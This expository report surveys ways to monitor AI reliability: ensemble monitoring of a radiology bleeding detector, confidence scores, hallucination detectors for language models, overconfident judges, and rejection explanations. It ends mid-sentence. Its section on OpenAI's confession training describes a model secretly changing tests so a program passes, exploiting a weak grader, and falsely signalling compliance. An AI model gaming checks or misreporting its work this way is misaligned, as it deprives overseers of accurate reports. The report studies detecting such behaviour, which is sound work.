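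In the test, the product was right on 2,327 scans and wrong on 592, odds of 3.9 to 1. When all five submodels agreed with it, it was right on 1,479 and wrong on 138, odds of 10.7 to 1. Agreement from all five therefore multiplied the odds that the product was right by only 2.7, about as much as agreement from one fully independent model with an accuracy of 73%.

### How EMM rates an answer

The submodels are neural networks, two ResNets and three DenseNets of different depths. They start from weights learned on ordinary photographs and then train on 18,370 head scans from a 2019 public competition, about 41% of which show bleeding. For a new scan, each submodel moves a window of 30 slices through it, averages the probabilities from the overlapping windows and outputs yes or no. EMM then counts how many of the five outputs match the product's.

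The count determines one of three confidence levels, which Carey describes as green, yellow and red in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*. Green means increased confidence in the product's answer, yellow means about the same confidence as without EMM, and red means decreased confidence. For red, the suggested action is to set the product's answer aside and read the scan in the usual way.

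An answer of "bleeding" gets a red rating if two or fewer submodels agree with it, while "no bleeding" gets one only if none do. Fang and colleagues chose these limits with advice from radiologists, using the product's accuracy at each level of agreement.

The test of EMM used 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed bleeding. The paper's counts imply that the product missed bleeding in 532 of those 1,315 scans and reported it in 60 scans that had none. The approximate figures in the table follow from the paper's accuracy gains and false-alarm rates.

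| Product's answer | Submodels that agree | Level | Scans | Product right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 5 | Increased | 653 | 97% |
| Bleeding | 3 or 4 | Similar | about 130 | about 85% |
| Bleeding | 0 to 2 | Decreased | about 60 | about 67% |
| No bleeding | 5 | Increased | 964 | 88% |
| No bleeding | 1 to 4 | Similar | about 990 | about 68% |
| No bleeding | 0 | Decreased | about 125 | about 20% |

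The red rating caught about 120 of the 592 errors, or one in five. Most of the others were missed bleeds with a yellow rating, because a single submodel that agrees with "no bleeding" prevents a red rating. The 138 errors with full agreement got a green rating and were mostly very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. Fang and colleagues warn that such agreement could give doctors false confidence.

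When the product's answer is "no bleeding" but all five submodels detect bleeding, their results are evidence of bleeding. About 80% of such scans in the test did show it. The suggested action for a red rating treats the rating as an undercutting defeater, a reason to ignore the product. A radiologist who did only that would also ignore the evidence of bleeding. EMM does not explain why the submodels' outputs differ from the product's, but this report later covers an approach that does.

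Fang and colleagues also used 281 scans that radiologists had labeled in detail to analyze which features were associated with full agreement. In scans with bleeding, the most important feature was the volume of the bleed. EMM is therefore most reassuring about large bleeds, which a radiologist would probably find anyway.

Adding submodels helped, but the gain leveled off at four or five. Training on more than about 10,000 scans added little. EMM's developers also report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) that its performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data represented some groups poorly.

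### How prevalence changes the value of a warning

In the test set, 45% of scans showed bleeding, far more than most departments see. Among 8,935 scans at the hospital in 2024, bleeding appeared in 35% of inpatients, 9% of outpatients and 7% of emergency patients. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled the test set to simulate bleeding rates of 30%, 15% and 5%.

They weighed the relative gain in accuracy from reviewing red-rated scans against the rate of false alarms, meaning red ratings on correct answers. For "bleeding" answers at a rate of 5%, they report a gain of 38% and a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. Carey gives 38.57% for the version published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025. The gain is a percentage of the product's correct "bleeding" answers, which would number about 300 in 10,000 scans, but the false-alarm rate fits the other figures only as a percentage of all 10,000.

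The next table converts both into approximate numbers of scans per 10,000.

| Scans with bleeding | "Bleeding": errors caught | "Bleeding": false alarms | "No bleeding": errors caught | "No bleeding": false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80 | 90 | 230 | 110 |
| 15% | 100 | 45 | 110 | 130 |
| 5% | 110 | 14 | 40 | 140 |

As bleeding becomes rarer, a larger share of the product's "bleeding" answers are wrong, so warnings about them are more likely to be correct. Warnings about "no bleeding" answers become less reliable because fewer of those answers are wrong. At a bleeding rate of 5%, 98% of the "no bleeding" answers are right.

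Fang and colleagues conclude that for "no bleeding" answers, the burden of false alarms outweighs the benefit at 15% and 5%. That conclusion gives an unnecessary review the same weight as a missed bleed. At 5%, the hospital would review about four scans correctly marked "no bleeding" for every missed bleed that EMM caught, which may be worthwhile because the condition can be fatal.

However, this calculation counts the product's errors that the warnings catch, and a radiologist reads the scan anyway. If radiologists alone found 95% of these bleeds, the warnings would prevent only about 2 missed diagnoses instead of 40, while still causing 140 needless reviews. They could prevent more than 2, since the bleeds that the product misses may also be hard for people to see.

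EMM would also catch fewer missed bleeds if the commercial product missed fewer. The product found about 60% of the bleeds in the test. If it found 94% and EMM still caught about a fifth of the misses, EMM would catch only 6 missed bleeds per 10,000 scans, assuming 5% of scans show a bleed. It would still raise about as many false alarms as before.

Fang and colleagues got similar results with a second detector, an open-source model that found more of the bleeds but was less accurate overall. They trained it on half of the competition's scans and the submodels on the other half, to imitate a product whose training data differs from theirs. But both halves came from the same hospitals and were labeled in the same way, so this is a weak test of what happens when the sources differ.

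### Other ways to watch a product

EMM's agreement rate, like the share of hours that COMPOSER declines, could reveal changes in patients or equipment. Hospitals can also check whether the product's performance has worsened by comparing its answers with radiologists' final reports. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) used a language model for this task in a study of 332,809 head scans. Because the reports exist only after the radiologist has decided, this method cannot warn anyone about the current scan.

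Another outside method needs no second detector. *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (2026) alters each scan in ways that resemble differences in position or scanning, runs the same model on every version and combines the results. This improved calibration for detectors of blood clots in the lungs and of bleeding, though the researchers tested simulated black boxes rather than commercial products. If the model made the same error on every version, the combined result would still look reliable.

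### A detector that reports its own confidence

A vendor can avoid the need for an outside monitor by supplying a confidence score. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Siemens prototype with such a score on 2,960 head scans from a hospital in Würzburg, Germany. The score ranges from 50% to 100% and combines a measure of how close the answer is to the decision threshold with a measure of the network's internal uncertainty. The prototype found 294 of 314 bleeds (93.6% sensitivity) and gave 101 false alarms (96.2% specificity).

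Tombach and colleagues tried cutoffs from 55% to 100% and chose 60%. They report an AUC (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.865 for scans above the cutoff, compared with 0.797 for all scans. Reviewing the scans below the cutoff would add 73 scans, or 2.46% of the total, to the radiologists' work.

It is unclear what these AUCs measure. Any ROC curve that passes through the prototype's sensitivity and specificity has an area of at least 0.90, so 0.797 cannot describe how well the prototype separates scans with bleeding from scans without. The 0.797 may be the failure AUROC of the confidence score.

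It is also unclear how Tombach and colleagues handled doubtful scans. According to the methods, they counted every scan below the cutoff as positive, so that a radiologist would check it. But in the results they compare all scans with those above 60%, as if they had excluded the doubtful ones. If they did, part of the gain comes automatically from the exclusion.

Suppose a detector scores three scans that show bleeding at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three that don't at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a scan that shows bleeding with one that doesn't, and the scan with bleeding has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUC is 0.89. Leaving out the two scans with scores closest to 0.5 raises the AUC to 1.0, but the detector hasn't improved, and someone still has to read the two omitted scans.

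*Artificial Intelligence with Statistical Confidence Scores* (2022), which introduced the two component scores, reports results for the 80% of scans with the highest confidence. Using only these scans raised the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.84 to 0.93 at hospitals that had supplied training data, and from 0.78 to 0.88 at hospitals that had not. The score is therefore good at finding easier scans, even at new hospitals, but the higher index does not measure performance on the remaining 20%.

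A fairer test includes the people who read the cases the AI does not. RSNA, a society of radiologists, describes a breast-screening study in which an AI read the 38% of mammograms where its predictions were certain and radiologists read the rest. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the mammograms it read and 0.87 on the others. Together, the AI and radiologists found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every mammogram.

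For the bleeding detector, the closest equivalent is the number of missed bleeds, which the cutoff reduced by three, to 16. Tombach and colleagues also report seven more correct detections, but the two changes should be equal because every bleed is either found or missed. Based on the lower figure, the cutoff caught about 15% of the missed bleeds, slightly less than the 19% that EMM caught with a different product and different patients. The other missed bleeds had confidence scores above 60%.

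Even these figures may be too favorable, because the researchers chose the cutoff on the same scans they used to measure its benefit. They also treated the radiologist's report as correct unless the AI disagreed with it, so a bleed that both missed counted as a correct negative. They advise reassessing the cutoff at other hospitals.

### What radiologists would do with the warning

Neither study tested whether warnings improve radiologists' decisions. Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists would always read a red-rated scan correctly, and Tombach and colleagues did not compare radiologists working with and without the AI. In their 2026 policy brief, the EMM developers urge policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring, but they report no trial with radiologists either. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*,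 30 clinicians read 150 head scans alone and then with an AI tool, but the study tested the effect of the tool rather than the effect of warnings about its errors.

Experiments on other medical tasks give mixed evidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), people making breast cancer diagnoses agreed less with an AI and took longer when it reported low confidence. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts who saw uncertainty scores still agreed with wrong blood cell classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those classifications had misleadingly low uncertainty scores.

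False reassurance from EMM could be worse than no warning, and EMM would have added a green rating to 117 of the bleeds that the commercial product missed. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes an experiment with 60 mammograms in which the AI wrongly cleared 14 of them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that such errors cut radiologists' median sensitivity from 71% to 39% and that the radiologists spent less time looking at the cancers.

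Reliance can also change over time, which a short experiment would not detect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some of that change may be justified trust, but a radiologist who rarely overrules the AI depends more on a warning to catch its mistakes.

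Radiologists may also read too much into agreement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists treat their own information and an AI's prediction as statistically independent even when the two overlap. A display showing that five out of five submodels agree could encourage the same mistake, because it looks like five separate opinions. Showing the error rate for that level of agreement would be more informative, but the rate has to be calculated for the local prevalence of bleeding. When all five submodels answer "no bleeding", the test results imply that about 1 answer in 15 is wrong where 30% of scans show bleeding, and about 1 in 110 where 5% do.

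## Detecting unreliable answers from language models

The bleeding detectors that Fang and colleagues ran side by side all answered yes or no, so it was easy to count how many agreed. But a language model answers in free text and can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris".

This variety also makes the output probability, which was a strong baseline for image classifiers, a less reliable warning signal. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, even if both are true. If a model divides its probability among six wordings of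 the right answer, each wording will also look doubtful.

A free-text answer can also include an explanation, which may be fluent even when the answer is false. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models answer "walk". A model could defend that answer by pointing out that 50 meters is a short distance, which is true and sounds sensible, but the car has to get there too.

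### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. They want to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes name the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

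The method samples ten answers at a setting that allows some variety. It also generates one answer at a setting that favors the most likely tokens, and the researchers check whether this answer is correct.

A second language model then groups the ten samples by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" when it is a reply to "What is the capital of France?", but not on its own. The program compares each answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

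Finally, the method computes the entropy of the groups, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose six of the ten answers name one city, three name another and one names a third city. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Shahbazi and Asudeh used base-2 logarithms, which would give 1.30 for the same split.

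This is the discrete version of the method, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version replaces the shares with probabilities computed from the tokens. These are averaged over the length of each answer so that long answers do not look more uncertain. The two versions performed about equally well.

The score is for the question as a whole, so in the example the city that came up only once gets the same 0.90 as the city that came up six times. Entropy can also rank questions differently from the size of the largest group. A five-to-five split has a lower entropy, 0.69, although each of its answers has less support than the city that came up six times out of ten. And when a question has many right answers, such as a request to name a French river, entropy can be high even if every answer is correct.

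Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and elementary math problems, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings. The researchers withheld the passages containing the answers because the models made too few errors when given them. The tests therefore measure how well the method works when models have to answer from memory and often guess.

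Some false alarms came from the grouping step. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping step separated these answers because the year does not imply the day, so the method flagged a correct answer.

Longer texts need to be split into separate claims, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of these answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

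### Probes of internal activations

Before it chooses a token, a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and predicts whether the answer is false. The simplest kind is a logistic regression:

P(false) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the weighted sum w·h + b is 1.5, the probe assigns the answer an 82% probability of being false.

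A probe needs only one answer and adds almost no computing time, but it requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet usually withhold from customers. Most probes also need labeled examples for training. Researchers can get these by grading the model's answers to questions with known answers, or by running the model on existing true and false responses. Some probes instead learn to predict semantic entropy, which requires repeated samples during training but no grades. These probes will probably share the weaknesses of semantic entropy.

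In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on three data sets, using existing responses. A logistic regression reached an average failure AUROC of 0.95, and none of the twelve more elaborate designs they tried did better. Much of the signal lay in one direction, which they found by subtracting the average activations for true responses from those for false ones. A score based only on this direction reached 0.83, and removing it from the activations reduced detection to chance.

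However, the direction differed between data sets. The directions for two data sets had a cosine of about 0.12, which makes them nearly perpendicular, so a probe that relies on one direction measures little of the other. Farquhar and colleagues' own probe also did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another.

Lee and colleagues also tested the direction on 817 answers that one model generated to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The failure AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. On existing TruthfulQA responses, the direction alone achieved 0.82 with the base version of the model. This is a fairer comparison than the 0.94 they cite, which came from a full probe. Even from 0.82, the drop is large enough that a developer should grade some of the model's own answers to a new kind of task before using a probe on it. In Lee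 and colleagues' experiments, the full logistic regression needed about 500 labeled examples to beat a simpler method designed for small samples.

### Stated confidence

The cheapest warning is to ask the model how sure it is. The question can take several forms, and they do not give the same results:

- The model adds a number to its answer, such as "80% confident".
- The model sees its finished answer and the question whether it is true or false. The score is the probability of the token for "true", so this form requires access to token probabilities.
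- The model estimates whether it can answer before it tries.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the true-or-false question in which the model also saw its ten sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. This version had a failure AUROC of 0.70. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, simply asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave an AUROC of 0.77 on one set of dialogues but only 0.54 on another.

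Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can estimate in advance if they will answer a question correctly. A model saw a math or science question and chose either to solve it or to pass it to a stronger system. Before being trained for this task, models overestimated their abilities and tried to answer too many questions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the model's record of five attempts at each question. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised the F1 score on math, averaged over the two choices, from 0.51 to 0.80. Semantic entropy, which needed five full answers per question, scored 0.75 on the same task.

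Models trained with reinforcement learning kept all of their original performance on math, while models trained to imitate the correct choice directly kept only 34% of it on average.

The definition of success was generous, though, because a math question counted as one the model could solve if any of its five attempts was right. A model that solves a question on 20% of its attempts will get at least one of five right 67% of the time. So "I can solve this" may be correct by this definition even when the answer the user gets is probably wrong.

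### How the methods compare

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 data sets covering questions, summaries, math, code and the use of software tools. The main tests used four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Every detector scored the same answers, which another language model had graded as right or wrong. The table gives the failure AUROC for question answering, averaged over up to eight data sets.

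| Warning | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| True-or-false question | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Average token probability (perplexity) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Probe trained on graded answers (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

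Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the original tests. It performed worse than average token probability on all four models and worse than stated confidence on three. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, five samples will all agree in 33% of cases and ten samples in only 11%, so unstable answers look certain more often when fewer are sampled. The questions also differed, since the benchmark includes multiple-choice questions and questions that come with a passage. Sampling noise might also explain why the probe trained to predict semantic entropy usually outperformed semantic entropy itself.

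The probe trained on graded answers had the best or joint best result in the table on all four models. But it had an advantage, because Li and colleagues trained it on 60% of each data set and tested it on another part of the same data set. Given how badly probes can transfer, its score on a new task could be much lower.

Results for other tasks varied widely. The same probe scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the use of software tools, but no detector exceeded 0.70 on summaries with any model. Semantic entropy performed close to chance on math with both Llama models, perhaps because two worked solutions can differ in many steps and still reach the same result.

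Scores near 0.5 in this benchmark call for some caution. The main comparison contains more than 500 results, and over 30 of them lie between 0.50 and 0.52, but none is below 0.50, although chance alone should have put some there. Li and colleagues may have reversed the scores of detectors that did worse than guessing, which would make the weakest detectors look better than they are.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers to every question, while probes and token probabilities need almost no computation beyond the first answer. Customers of a commercial model may not have access to its activations or token probabilities, in which case they can use only the model's stated confidence or a comparison of sampled answers.

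### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes consistently, however many answers are sampled. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the answer were right. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

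In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When asked the same questions repeatedly, it gives the same answer every time for 70 of those 80 and varies on the other 10. All the questions with varied answers have the same entropy, so the failure AUROC depends on how many of the 20 wrong answers the model repeats every time.

| Wrong answers the model repeats every time | Failure AUROC |
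|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.94 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.69 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.44 |

In the last row, every answer with a warning is correct. A good result on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that the warning will work on another set where the model's errors are more consistent.

Hu and colleagues built a test, Scientist QA, that leads models to make many confident errors. For pairs of scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles, they wrote a description that fits both, then added a fact that rules one out. A simplified example describes a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may still answer "Einstein" because his name appears so often beside "special relativity" in its training data.

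The researchers gave 2,925 such questions to models from four companies, with web search turned off. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning. Many errors occurred even though the model could supply the relevant facts. When the researchers asked separately about the decisive fact for each of the two scientists, GPT-5.2 answered both questions correctly in 53–58% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist.

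Hu and colleagues then tested whether detectors could find the errors of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Warning | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 |
| Contradictions among sampled answers (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.58 |
| Three detectors based on internal activations | 0.57–0.66 |
| Checker with the scientists' profiles, one-sided | 0.81 |
| Checker with the profiles, comparing both candidates | 0.99 |

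The checker did so well because it was given the facts, so this is not a fair comparison of methods. Still, the result shows that outside evidence can expose errors that neither disagreement nor activations reveal. If the profiles are available, though, it is simpler to give them to the model before it answers. When Hu and colleagues did this with the larger models, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. A checker is most useful when the evidence arrives after the model has answered or when the model does not use it.

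Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, looked for persistent errors more systematically. They asked two models each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the error as recoverable. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they classed it as persistent. (They call persistent errors "confabulations", almost the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.)

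About 36% of the errors were persistent. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to answer "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4%, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. However, an error counted as expressing uncertainty if the model expressed doubt under any of the many versions of the question, so a user who asked only once might still get a confident wrong answer.

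On average, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining persistent errors and 31% of the cases with expressed uncertainty. Results varied widely between detectors, with those that used internal activations doing best on persistent errors and those that relied on the model's words doing worst. Kim and colleagues warn that a detector can appear successful just by flagging answers in which the model already expresses doubt. OpenHalDet leaves out cases where the model declines to answer, which may be another reason for its lower scores.

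In long answers, one error can lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long texts by models of the Qwen3 family against the web. An unsupported claim made the next claim 8% more likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 71% more likely in one with 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for the later claims in a run of unsupported ones than for the first. For example, after making an unsupported claim that someone studied medicine, a model may invent a matching hospital career, with little variation between samples. Chakrabarti doesn't report whether entropy also fell for supported claims over the same stretch, so the result doesn't show how many later errors a detector would miss. Still, readers have reason to distrust the claims that follow a flagged one, even if those aren't flagged.

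### Overconfident judges

Developers often have a second language model judge an answer, and the judge can also state how confident it is in its verdict. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 9,852 items. The judges looked for problems such as factual errors, claims that a source did not support, contradictions and ignored instructions. Five were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. The sixth was OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general language model that the researchers asked for a verdict and a probability without an explanation.

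All six models were overconfident on average, and the two GPT-6 models were the worst. gpt-6-sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points. It gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. For gpt-6-luna, the GPT-6 decision model, the gap was 18 points, and only 77% of its verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

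The stated confidence of gpt-6-sol still helps to decide which verdicts to check first, although the probabilities are too high to use in Chow's rule as they stand. The 12% of verdicts with stated confidence below 0.9 contained 31% of the errors, so a verdict in that group was about three times as likely to be wrong as one outside it.

Liu and colleagues had the most accurate decision model judge every item, then passed its least confident verdicts to another decision model. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points over the best single decision model for false facts, unsupported claims about the world and conflicts with a source. On these errors, the method matched or beat gpt-6-sol at 1–3% of its cost. It helped little with contradictions and failures to follow instructions, where the decision models' confidence was also least reliable.

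Judges with the same balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. In the test of whether answers agreed with their sources, gpt-6-sol and a decision model called pplx both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. Suppose each judged 1,000 answers, 50 of which contained an unsupported claim.

| | gpt-6-sol | pplx |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers flagged | 47 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Good answers flagged | 274 of 950 | 30 of 950 |
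| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 53% |

A medical publisher might accept the extra checking to find 13 more bad answers, but a company that screens millions of routine replies probably would not.

### Confessions

A judge sees only the finished answer, but the model that wrote it may have information about how it produced the answer, such as whether it took a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report this information. After the main answer, a system message prompts the model for a second output, the confession, which must list all the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

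Asking the model for a justification would have a different effect. Suppose a model has to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, and it secretly changes the tests instead. The grader does not notice and awards 1 point. If the grader also reads the model's justification before scoring the answer, the model loses that point by honestly describing the trick. Training would then favor justifications that hide it.

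In confession training, a separate reward model scores only the confession, and only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer. The model in the example would keep its 1 point for the program and could earn another for admitting what it did. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained from the bad behavior.

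In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes a number after each sentence, as if to prove that it has complied, but one sentence marked "12" has 20 words. A justification could have cited these numbers as evidence. The confession instead states that the answer did not meet the requirement and that the model tried to count and failed.

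OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior, including inventing facts and trying to cheat a grader. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it complied. Judging how reliable the confessions were therefore also requires the rate of misbehavior in each test. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its violations, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth, it failed to confess to 44%.

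Another experiment used a weak model to grade both the main answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes in its main answers, so their scores from the weak grader rose while their scores from a stronger one fell. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest report backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one.

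That explanation is less convincing when the grader cannot check the report. A model can falsely claim "I followed every instruction" without inventing an elaborate story, and a grader may reward the claim if the violation leaves no trace. Developers could test for this with tasks where they know of a violation but the grader has no evidence of it.

Like semantic entropy, confessions can miss errors that a model makes consistently. OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realized its mistake. A model that consistently confuses two scientists could write an honest confession that omits the error. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept because it used relatively little computation and data, and describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behavior, not to prevent it.

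## Explaining why a prediction was rejected

A language model's confession can include a reason for doubt, but most rejections come without one. COMPOSER, for example, gives the same "indeterminate" label whether a patient's blood tests are missing or unusual. Since 2022, André Artelt, Barbara Hammer and colleagues at Bielefeld University have developed ways to explain rejections. They apply methods for explaining predictions to the rule that decides whether to withhold a prediction.

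### One loan application, explained three ways

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. It adds 1 point for every $1,000 of monthly income and 0.1 for every year in the current job, then subtracts 0.5 for every credit card after the first and a fixed 2.5. It predicts "repay" at a score of 1 or more and "default" at −1 or less. Between those scores, it makes no prediction and passes the application to a loan officer. An applicant with $3,000 a month, four years in the job and two credit cards scores 3 + 0.4 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 0.4, so the model makes no prediction.

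A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a prediction. Here an extra $600 a month would be enough, because it raises the score to 1. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, search for the case x′ that minimizes the total change from the original x:

minimize Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|, subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

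Here r is the model's certainty and θ is the lowest certainty at which it makes a prediction. Adding up absolute changes favors solutions that alter only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

The condition does not specify which prediction the model should make. If the applicant earned $2,200, the score would be −0.4, and the smallest change that meets the condition would be to earn $600 less, but the model would then predict default. A bank that wants to give applicants useful advice would also have to require that the new prediction be "repay".

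To test whether counterfactuals find the cause of a rejection, Artelt and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the features in four data sets, three of them medical. In cases that the model rejected only after this change, the explanations named an average of 96–100% of the noisy features with one rejection rule but 45–72% with another, for which the explanations were shorter. The smallest change that reverses a rejection need not undo all the damage. If clerical errors had lowered both an applicant's income and years in the job, correcting the income alone might be enough.

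This measure also doesn't penalize explanations that name irrelevant features. A baseline that used the nearest accepted training case as the explanation found every noisy feature in the wine data. But in the main tests, its explanations changed all 13 features.

An "even if" explanation, or semifactual, describes a change that would have made no difference. For example, the model would still have declined to make a prediction even if the applicant had earned $500 more a month (a score of 0.9) or had spent eight years in the job (0.8). The method in *Even if* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) looks for large changes to a few features that leave the case rejected without making the model less certain. It produces several explanations for each case and penalizes those that reuse a feature.

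Such explanations can show people where effort would be wasted, but Artelt and Hammer warn that the explanations can also convince people that nothing would change the outcome. That belief would be false in this example, since an extra $500 and no second card would bring the score to 1.4. In 12 combinations of model and data set, between 40% and 100% of the explanations met the basic requirements.

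*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) uses LIME's idea of fitting a simple model to altered copies of a case. The program records which copies the real model declines to predict, then fits a small decision tree to reproduce those decisions. In the loan example, the tree might learn the rule "decline if income is below $3,600". This method works with any model and any rejection rule, but the tree only approximates the real model's behavior. For example, an applicant with $3,300 a month, four years in the job and no second card scores 1.2, so the bank's model would predict "repay", although under the tree's rule it would decline to predict.

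The tree rejected the original case 31–100% of the time, depending on the data set and classifier. When it did not, it was being used to explain a rejection it had failed to reproduce. The features that mattered most to the tree included only 18–58% of the noisy features, and counterfactuals based on the tree included 4–50% of them.

Perfect agreement did not guarantee a useful reason either. With a random forest on breast cancer data, the tree always agreed with the rejection, but its counterfactuals changed an average of only 0.52 features, so at least about half of them changed nothing. This can happen when the model rejects every altered copy, because the tree then learns to reject everything, which is accurate but doesn't explain the rejection. *I do not know! but why?* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2023) continued the work on explanations that can be used with any model.

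### The smallest set of values that guarantees a rejection

Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, ask which of an applicant's values are enough to guarantee a rejection, whatever the others are. Their method, MINABRO, works for linear models like the bank's, which add up weighted features. It finds the smallest set E of features for which

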